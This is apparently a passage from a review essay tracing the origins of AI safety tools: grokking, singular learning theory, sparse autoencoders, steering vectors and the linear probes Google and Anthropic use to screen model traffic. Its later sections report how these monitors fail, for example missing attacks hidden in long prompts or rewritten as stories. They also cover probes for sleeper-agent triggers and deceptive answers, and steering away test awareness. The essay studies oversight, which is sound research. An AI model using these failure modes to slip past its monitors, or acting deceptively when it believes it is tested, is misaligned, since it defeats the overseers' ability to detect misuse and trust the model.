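They still wanted researchers to study grokking. They credited research on it with moving the field towards better progress measures and leading one group to find and fix a numerical instability in the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. They recommended using puzzles like grokking to test broad theories of how networks learn.

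Their paper also defends justifying research in advance. They answer the objection that some research is driven purely by curiosity by saying that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. Others object that nobody can predict which theories will be useful, and they reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. That reply is reasonable for someone choosing among explanations of grokking, but it has less force for the discovery of grokking, which nobody chose to pursue.

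The main challenge to their view comes from Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), who looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* They examined ten of the versions that OLMoE's developers had saved during training and published. They had to change the definition of grokking because language models typically see each passage about once, and developers care about performance on tasks quite unlike the training data. They counted a passage as memorized once its loss fell to a low level and stayed there. They measured generalization by scores on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge, after brief further training to make the model follow instructions.

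They reported that such a model does not show the grokking seen in small networks, where the network memorizes most of the data together and test scores jump together later. Instead, they found grokking locally, in groups of related data. They sorted training passages by when the model memorized them, sorted test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and matched groups with similar content. In the matched groups they display, test performance rose long after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for groups that took longer to memorize.

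This evidence is weaker than it looks. Questions chosen because the model began answering them reliably at a certain point will show a jump there, whatever the cause. The researchers also focused on passages memorized early, to leave more of the run to study, and this makes a delay more likely to appear. They also acknowledge that low loss on a passage the model has not yet seen cannot be memorization in the usual sense, and that earlier work might have called it generalization.

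Their second result may prove more useful. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks, so researchers can record the route each piece takes. As training went on, similar passages took increasingly similar routes, even after the model's loss on them had stopped falling. Two measures of this correlated strongly with later test scores and needed almost no extra computation, so they could help a developer monitor a training run. But they track general performance, and a safety team would want warning of particular abilities.

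*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by working on a smaller scale. It tracked models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters as they learned five points of English grammar, and split the test examples by what had appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose first on the familiar examples and later on the others. However, the grammatical rules had probably appeared in other training sentences, so the delay is only an analogue of grokking, as the title indicates.

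Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings from grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. There is stronger evidence for the general idea that a mechanism can form before the behavior it supports. They describe work on language models in which a pattern of attention to sentence structure formed before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing the pattern delayed the improvement.

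### A test bed and a concept

Grokking reaches the second of the four outcome levels. Safety researchers use it to reason about sudden changes and to test methods, with little compute, on networks they can fully understand. It has not given them a working method for a safety task. Barez and his coauthors call grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, but add that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective. A useful monitor would track a quantity during training, trigger a response when it left an agreed range and check that the response had worked. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

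Grokking was not the only source of these ideas. Nanda and colleagues took the idea of hidden progress measures from Barak and colleagues, who published it in 2022. The same year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied a sudden change in language models directly. They tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text, and found that this ability appeared abruptly. Safety researchers would probably have become interested in sudden changes during training even if no one at OpenAI had forgotten to stop the run that led to the discovery of grokking.

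The timing is mixed evidence in the dispute over two-week checks. The finding was immediately striking, and safety researchers were using it within about a year, so a short trial would not have ended the work. But more than four years after Power's paper, no safety tool has come from it, and much of the later work explains one small arithmetic task in more detail.

Nanda and colleagues also hoped for task-independent progress measures that researchers could apply to large models without first working out what each part does. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a statistical theory developed before grokking was discovered.

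## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology founded it in the late 1990s to find out how accurately such models predict. The local learning coefficient is a version of the theory's central quantity that researchers can estimate for a single trained network.

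### Models with many equally good settings

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting before any data arrive. It then raises the probability of the settings that fit the data well, and the updated probabilities form the posterior. To predict, it averages over all the settings instead of choosing one, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

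The standard theory of how accurate these predictions become assumes that different settings compute different functions, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. A model that satisfies both assumptions is called regular, and any other model is called singular.

Neural networks are singular. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by one weight, a, and then by another, b. The settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) both compute 6x, so they can't be told apart by the network's behavior. If the correct output is always 0, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, and on a graph of a against b these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity. The Hessian there contains only zeros, so formulas that need its inverse, such as the influence function, break down. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry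 and Bayesian Statistics*, writes that almost all models that extract hidden structure from data are singular.

Watanabe wanted to know how fast the prediction error of models with singularities shrinks as the training data grow. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, he called answering this question one of the main purposes of learning theory. The *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, describes his project as a study of these models' prediction accuracy. For the following year, he planned to calculate the accuracy of particular models and run simulations to show that the work had practical uses. The project had no safety purpose.

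### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main result concerns the free energy, which measures how poorly a model and its prior together account for the data. Lower is better. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from:

1. Suppose there are n training examples. A setting θ with average loss L(θ) gives those examples a probability of e^(−nL(θ)).
2. Averaging this probability over the prior gives the probability of the data under the model as a whole. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that average.
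3. Let L₀ be the lowest possible loss. A setting whose loss is well over 1/n higher contributes almost nothing to the average. The average is therefore roughly e^(−nL₀) times V(1/n), where V(ε) is the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest.
4. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ for some number λ, so V(1/n) is roughly n^(−λ).
5. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n.

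In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved a more exact version that adds a much smaller term in log log n. The fourth step is difficult because the low-loss region around a singularity can have a very complicated shape. For that step he relied on a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which shows how to change coordinates so that the loss near any singularity becomes a simple product of powers.

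The learning coefficient λ equals d/2 in a regular model with d parameters. In a singular model it is at most d/2 and usually less, so the model behaves as though it had fewer parameters. After n examples, the average prediction error is the expected increase in F from one more example, about λ/n. Watanabe calculated λ for a network that sums two units with two weights each, on a task where the correct output is always 0. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2, but this network has λ = 2/3. After 1,000 examples, its expected error is about 0.0007, compared with 0.002 for the regular model.

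The learning coefficient describes how quickly the region of parameters with loss below a tolerance shrinks as that tolerance is lowered. With a single parameter w whose best value is 0, the size of this region is its width.

| Loss | Width at tolerance 0.01 | Width at tolerance 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| w has no effect | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

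When the loss is w², the width of the region where the loss stays within a given tolerance depends on the square root of the tolerance, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the region tenfold. When the loss is w⁴, the width depends on the fourth root and shrinks only about threefold. The Hessian cannot distinguish w⁴ from a loss that does not depend on w, because both have zero curvature at w = 0. When the loss is a sum of separate terms for separate parameters, their learning coefficients add up, so the total, λ, acts as a count of the directions that the data pin down, with loosely constrained directions counting for less.

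The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner's posterior can shift abruptly from one region of settings to another as the number of examples grows. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the second region's better fit lowers F by 100, but its complexity adds about 368, so the posterior concentrates on the simpler region. With 100,000 examples, the better fit lowers F by 1,000 and the complexity adds only about 461, so the posterior concentrates on the second region. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. Physicists call an abrupt change like this a phase transition, and it is the part of the theory that later interested people worried about sudden changes in AI systems.

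### Estimating the coefficient near a trained network

Nobody can calculate the free energy of a large network directly, because that means averaging over every possible setting of its weights. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), also by Watanabe, showed that the average loss under a suitably flattened posterior has the same leading terms as the free energy, which gives a practical way to estimate it. Before the theory reached AI safety, researchers used this criterion to choose between statistical models in fields such as ecology, astronomy and the study of COVID-19 outbreaks.

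Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the shortcut to one trained network, w*. They drew settings w near w* and measured how much worse they did on average:

λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

Here Lₙ is the loss on the n training examples. The draws come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favors settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. A larger γ keeps them closer. In practice the procedure resembles further training with noise:

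1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Compute the gradient on a small batch of data and take a small step downhill.
3. Pull the parameters slightly back towards w* and add random noise.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the original loss and multiply by nβ.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. The formula gives the right answers in the simple cases above. Without the pull towards w*, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

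Lau and his coauthors checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. These networks compute very simple functions, but their loss has complicated singularities. A 2024 result by Miki Aoyagi gives the networks' exact coefficients, and the estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. When the group trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to higher test accuracy and a lower coefficient. The training loss did not reflect these differences in most of the runs, because it had fallen to zero.

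### A safety agenda built on the theory

The theory acquired an explicit safety purpose in July 2023, when Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, announced an alignment agenda for studying how structure forms in networks during training. The agenda aimed to build tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and two colleagues (2023), described it in more detail. One of those colleagues, Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, was also a coauthor of Lau's. That October the four announced Timaeus, a research organization devoted to AI safety. A year later, in the AXRP interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory while Timaeus tried to get the tools working on the most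 advanced models as quickly as possible.

The argument for monitoring a model during training is that auditors of a finished model can only find problems that already exist. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares such audits to autopsies and hopes that monitoring will reveal the precursors of unsafe behavior early enough to change the training.

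The standard example of a sudden change is the induction head, a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a repeated pattern. One head marks which word came before each word. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Olsson and colleagues found that language models improved abruptly just as these heads formed. According to Kendiukhov, they studied 34 transformers and saw this improvement in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

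In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, Hoogland (2024) describes experiments on small transformers. He and his colleagues reported that in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, develops in discrete, interpretable stages. Changes in the local learning coefficient during training marked these stages. Lau's paper mentions related experiments on a toy model of superposition, in which the loss fell in steps while the coefficient rose in steps. Each improvement in fit came with more complexity, which is consistent with the trade-off in the free energy formula.

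A single local learning coefficient for a whole network does not show where a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the coefficient for individual components of a two-layer transformer, varying one component's parameters while holding the others fixed. It uses the resulting curves to track how attention heads that start out alike take on different jobs.

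*Patterning* (2026) went from observing these changes to causing them. It reweighted the training data of a small language model to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit. In a synthetic task that two algorithms could solve equally well, it used their learning coefficients to determine which data would make a network learn one or the other. This comes closest to the goal of preventing unwanted capabilities, because a developer would like to be able to choose an honest network over one that only looks honest on the training data. But the researchers knew both algorithms beforehand, and a developer facing that choice would not know them.

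### A test on a billion parameters

By 2026 researchers had estimated the coefficient for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but nobody had independently worked out the mechanism that the estimates were supposed to reflect in any of these models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tried to do so for Pythia-1B, an open language model whose developers saved 154 versions during training. They used a task in which the model must close nested brackets in the right order.

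They first found the circuit for this task without singular learning theory. They switched off each of the model's 144 components in turn, traced how the important ones affected one another and assigned 26 of them to a five-stage circuit. To check the assignment, they removed the directions that the circuit seemed to use to remember which brackets were open. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

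They then compared the geometry with the circuit. In the final model, ranking the components by their estimated coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off. The rank correlation was 0.64, which is respectable for a method that isn't specific to brackets. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Across training, changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its importance, meaning how much the model depended on it, with a median correlation of 0.51. When Ji and his coauthors replaced each component's importance history with the model-wide median, the correlation was still 0.50, so curvature mostly followed a trend that all the components shared. The count of constrained directions, a measure similar to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked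 the growth of components in the bracket circuit (0.09).

Redundancy also caused a problem, because eight attention heads in the first layer back one another up. Switching off all eight at once did far more damage than the total from switching them off one at a time. The heads' summed curvature tracked that total but not the effect of losing all eight together. A monitor that added up readings from separate components could therefore miss a capability that several of them share.

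The finding that most challenges the theory is that everything beyond ordinary curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate, as long as the parameters stayed close enough to the trained ones to preserve the model's predictions. The usual sampling procedure registered more than curvature only because it moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the predictions. A stronger pull towards the trained parameters prevented this, but then the estimate no longer reflected the data. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, anyone who uses the coefficient on a large model now has to show that curvature alone would not have done as well.

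### Objections and replies

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learners, but nobody trains large networks that way. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best-understood method for singular models and distinguishes it from gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter setting. In the example above, a Bayesian learner moves to the more accurate region at about 43,000 examples because it weighs every setting at once. Gradient descent starts from one setting and may never reach that region. *Patterning* depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favors.

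One reply is that the local learning coefficient describes the loss around a network regardless of how training reached that point. The ResNet18 results support this, because changes to gradient descent moved the coefficient in a consistent direction. But this reply only justifies using the coefficient as a measurement. The theory became attractive for safety because of the idea that sudden changes occur when one region's free energy falls below another's, and that idea still needs evidence from networks trained in the normal way.

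Researchers also struggle to tell whether their estimates are right. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampling procedure converges, and that tuning it can be demanding when the true value is unknown. Exact values are known only for a few models, including some mixture models and deep linear networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports having to tune the sampler to keep it numerically stable even on small problems. Lau and his coauthors accept that they cannot calibrate their ResNet18 estimates, but argue that comparisons are still informative if only one thing changes between two networks. That is reasonable for comparing batch sizes, but less reassuring for a developer comparing versions of one model months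 apart, because the sampler's errors may change along with the model.

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A low coefficient means that a solution takes up a lot of room among the possible settings, but this doesn't explain why the solutions that take up the most room should work on new data. One could design a model in which useless functions take up the most room, and the free energy formula would apply to it just as well. The objection is a sound criticism of claims that the theory explains why deep learning succeeds. It matters less for monitoring, where the coefficient can be useful without such an explanation.

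A monitor has to predict something, but most of the results so far are explanations after the fact. Hoogland's stages became interpretable only after researchers had examined what the model could do in each of them. Barez and colleagues describe developmental interpretability as aiming more to understand how models develop than to forecast their behavior. The field's vocabulary can hide the difference between explanation and prediction. A commenter under *Announcing Timaeus* asked people who write "phase transition" to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, since a claim about the underlying mechanism needs more evidence. Supporters can answer that every science has to describe before it predicts, and *Patterning* did make a prediction, because it chose the data first and then observed what the network learned. Deep learning theorists outside the safety community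 also take the effort seriously. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that developmental interpretability shares its goal of a fundamental mechanics of learning but uses different tools.

### What a safety tool would have to do

Singular learning theory is at the level of a concept in use. Safety researchers reason with it and have a technique for measuring its central quantity, but they have not yet used that technique for a safety task on a model where they didn't already know the answer. The safety agenda came 24 years after Watanabe's 1999 proof, the clearest case so far of a delay too long for any short trial period to cover. The delay had little to do with safety researchers waiting for the theory to mature. The estimator for large networks appeared in the same year as the agenda, and some of the same people worked on both.

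An alarm based on the coefficient would have to go off before ordinary behavioral tests detected the change. Tying the alarm to a particular capability would be hard, because Ji's results suggest that much of the signal is a trend common to the whole model. Developers would also need to know how often the alarm misses something dangerous forming and how often it goes off falsely, since pausing the training of a large model is expensive.

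To test the monitor fairly, researchers could train a model to develop a harmful ability at a set time without telling the people running the monitor when. Those people would report when and where they thought the ability had formed, and the researchers would compare their answers with those from the loss curve, plain curvature and a set of behavioral tests.

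## Sparse coding, word vectors and linear probes

The monitors that developers already run on live AI systems are much simpler than one based on the local learning coefficient would be. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent safety papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, as the first stage in screening their models' traffic for misuse.

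Probes depend on the idea that a network stores a feature, a property of its input, as a direction in its activations. Three lines of research led to this idea, none with a safety purpose. The first modeled the brain's visual system, the second was for language processing, and the third examined what information each layer of a network contains.

### A model of the visual cortex

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. They suspected that the brain describes each scene using only a few active cells out of many. To test this, they wrote a program that learned a set of patterns from small patches of nature photographs. Adding up a few of the patterns in the right amounts had to rebuild any patch. For a patch x, the program minimized

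‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

Here φᵢ is the i-th pattern and aᵢ is the amount of it used. The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the amounts used. One choice for S(a) is the absolute value of a. The number λ sets how much error the program allows in exchange for using fewer patterns. The program alternated between finding the best amounts for each patch and adjusting the patterns.

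The patterns the program learned were short edges at different places and angles, much like those the cells respond to, although nobody had programmed it to look for edges. The following year, Olshausen and Field studied sets that had more patterns than a patch had pixels. They were trying to understand the brain, but the same arrangement later became useful for networks that seem to have more features than units.

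Machine learning researchers adopted the sparse coding objective to build better classifiers. One of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested on adversarial examples in 2013 was built on a sparse autoencoder with 400 units. Researchers at Google thus knew about sparse autoencoders ten years before anyone used one to interpret a language model.

### Arithmetic with words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft and Google were training networks to predict words from their neighbors. Each word gets a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and training moves the vectors of words used in similar contexts closer together. They found that differences between vectors often had a consistent meaning. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", they calculated

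v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

and looked for the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, which was "queen". With made-up vectors of two numbers, let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 3) and king (5, 1). The sum is (5, 3), so the method works if the vector for queen is near that point. One of the 2013 papers reported answering almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogies this way.

The famous example, "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen", slightly overstates how well the method works. The search usually excludes the three words in the question, and later researchers found that without this rule the nearest word is often "king" itself. The result still gave researchers a memorable case of a direction representing a meaning that no single number in the vector represented.

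Szegedy's group cited this work when it reported its finding about directions. Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced feature visualization in 2009, was a coauthor. The group took a layer's activations φ(x), chose a random direction v and searched a set of unseen images for those with the largest φ(x)·v. It did this for handwritten digits and for photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. The group concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than its individual units, represents the meaning.

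The analogy between word vectors and the layers of a neural network was partly apt. Word vectors carry information only in their positions relative to one another, so rotating them all together changes nothing, and the individual coordinates are arbitrary. A typical network layer applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. A rotation would change the result, so individual units can be special. This may be why later researchers found that units were meaningful more often than random directions.

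### Probing the layers

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal wanted a better intuition for what the middle layers of a network do. In 2016 they trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer and compared how well the classifiers predicted the correct label. If h is a layer's activation vector, the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network alone. In two leading image classifiers, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer. They also suggested using probes to diagnose networks that were training badly.

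*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes. Barez and colleagues' history includes similar work on language from 2015, and Szegedy's group had trained a car detector on the frozen last layer of a large network in 2013. The basic method was therefore in use before it had a name, and safety researchers did not depend on one paper for it.

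Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations revealed sentence length, parts of speech or the roles words play in a sentence. They also found the method's main weakness, which is that a probe can detect information in the activations that the network doesn't use. A powerful enough probe can even learn the task itself, so researchers began to compare probes with ones trained on meaningless labels.

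### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows how sparse coding, word arithmetic and probes fit together. Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

- A points along (1, 0).
- B points along (−0.5, 0.87).
- C points along (−0.5, −0.87).

An input containing A at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). The first unit rises with A and falls with B or C, so it has several meanings, like the units Olah's team found in image classifiers.

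The activation alone doesn't determine the amount of each feature, because the three directions add up to zero. The amounts (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. If the sparsity penalty equals λ times the total amount, it is 2λ for the first answer, 5λ for the second and 8λ for the third, so minimizing it selects the first, which is correct. The penalty also makes the recovered amount slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the best amount of A minimizes (2 − a)² + 0.2a, which gives 1.9 instead of 2.

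The method relies on features rarely occurring together. If A, B and C are all present at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none of them is present.

Finding the best amounts for every activation takes a search, so a sparse autoencoder learns to guess them in one step:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c.

The matrix W turns the activation x into a score for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The second matrix, V, rebuilds the activation from the amounts z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, as in 1996. If the rows of W are the directions A, B and C and there are no offsets, the activation (2, 0) gives scores of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), which is correct. But if A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder misses B, which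 the slower search would have found.

Probing for A is easier because it doesn't require calculating how much B or C is present. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the probe gives the first activation a score of +1, indicating that A is present. An input containing only B at strength 1 scores −1.5, indicating that A is absent. The probe would still miss A at strength 2 if B were also present at strength 3.

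The same case is a reason to be cautious about random directions. Inputs with a lot of A score highest along (0.8, 0.6). Someone who looked only at the top images would see that they shared A and might call the direction meaningful, although it is only partly aligned with A.

### From sparse coding to language models

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, tried to "unfold" the units of a one-layer language model with a sparse autoencoder, as Olah's team had hoped to do in 2020. They broke down a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, most of which people found easier to interpret than the units. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently applied the method to small open language models the same year. Both groups, working 27 years after Olshausen and Field's paper, gave safety as a motive.

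Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and others responded to deception, flattery or flaws in computer code. When the researchers set the bridge feature to a high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

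These features were better than a picture made for one unit, because the researchers could change a feature and observe the effect. But about 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a large sample of text, and the rebuilt activations missed up to 35% of the variation in the originals. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. The last problem matters most for an auditor, because a feature that appears in only one training run may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

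Word arithmetic returned as well. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL, an older language model, on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They added a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new prompt:

h′ = h + c(h_love − h_hate).

After a steering vector was added to the model's activations, a prompt that began with "I hate you because" tended to continue affectionately. In the two-dimensional case, adding 2B to the activation (2, 0) gives (1, 1.73), which later layers would read as equal amounts of A and B. Making a steering vector requires no training, only two example texts and a choice of layer and strength. Anthropic also subtracted a direction to correct for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

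Safety researchers have also used probes. In the sleeper-agent experiment, probes detected whether a hidden trigger was active. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes for deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes had an AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer gets a higher score than an honest one, of between 0.96 and 0.999. Guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still did not consider this sufficient for a robust defense, because the deception came from scenarios that they or others had set up.

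### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in a user's message. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages it had not been trained on. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar kinds of messages. Probes trained on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that rebuilding discarded useful information. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

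Another team's results suggest that the failure was not just bad luck or bad tuning. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on 113 classification datasets, including versions with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test examples, where a ready-made set of meaningful features ought to help. The autoencoder sometimes won on an individual dataset. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, adding autoencoder features to the choices did not consistently improve performance. They also found that simpler methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders, such as spotting mislabeled data.

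AxBench (2025), a benchmark built by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, tested methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. It used hundreds of concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
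| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering. Language researchers had already warned that a direction can separate two kinds of text without affecting what the model does. Prompting beat all the activation methods at steering by a wide margin, so steering vectors are useful only for tasks that prompts can't do. One plausible task is removing a model's awareness of being tested, because a prompt about it would draw the model's attention to the test.

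Supporters of autoencoders have two good replies. First, Dana Arad and colleagues reported later in 2025 that choosing features by their effect on the model's output made steering two to three times better. Second, all these tests began with a concept the researchers had already named and could label, so they didn't measure an autoencoder's main attraction, which is that it may reveal a feature nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders work for exploring models, but as classifiers they have mostly done worse than simpler methods.

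### Probes for Gemini

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already produced. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double a company's costs. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like requests from people defending computers, and both look like ordinary programming.

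The plain probe scored each token with w·x and averaged the scores. It worked reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly all the attacks hidden in the long test prompts, which had about 900,000 tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a prompt of that length belong to an attack and score +10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

One remedy is to keep a running average that quickly discounts older tokens, and use its highest value. This found almost all the long attacks but also flagged a lot of harmless material. Kramár and colleagues instead designed a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, then averages the results within windows of ten tokens, giving important tokens more weight. The score is the highest window average, so surrounding text can't dilute an attack.

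| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe from earlier work | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Plain linear probe | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
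| Linear probe with running average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

In the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. This is how the plain probe could miss 99% of one kind of attack and still have an overall error of only 6%. The weighting makes sense for a product with a huge number of harmless users, but a government worried about one successful attack might choose a different one.

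Kramár and colleagues' best probe had an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they write that it beat all the language models they tested. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. The researchers also combined the two methods, using the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining cases to a language model. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

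They report that this work informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They also acknowledge that probes do little against attackers who adapt. The column for disguised attacks covers harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, and the windowed probe missed more than two in five of them. Probes meant to guard language models thus share the weakness that Szegedy found in image classifiers.

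### Probes for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer as Claude writes its answer. The probe is part of Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the probe's design, had also led one of the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders.

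Two changes to the probe's training each reduced the number of successful attacks, and they worked best together. The first was to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not set off an alarm. The second was to give more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a high score. With the new weighting, the score could stay low until the harmful part began.

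By one calculation, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need around 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe uses the model's activations rather than the text, and its mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than those of two text classifiers did with each other. This made the combination more accurate than either one alone.

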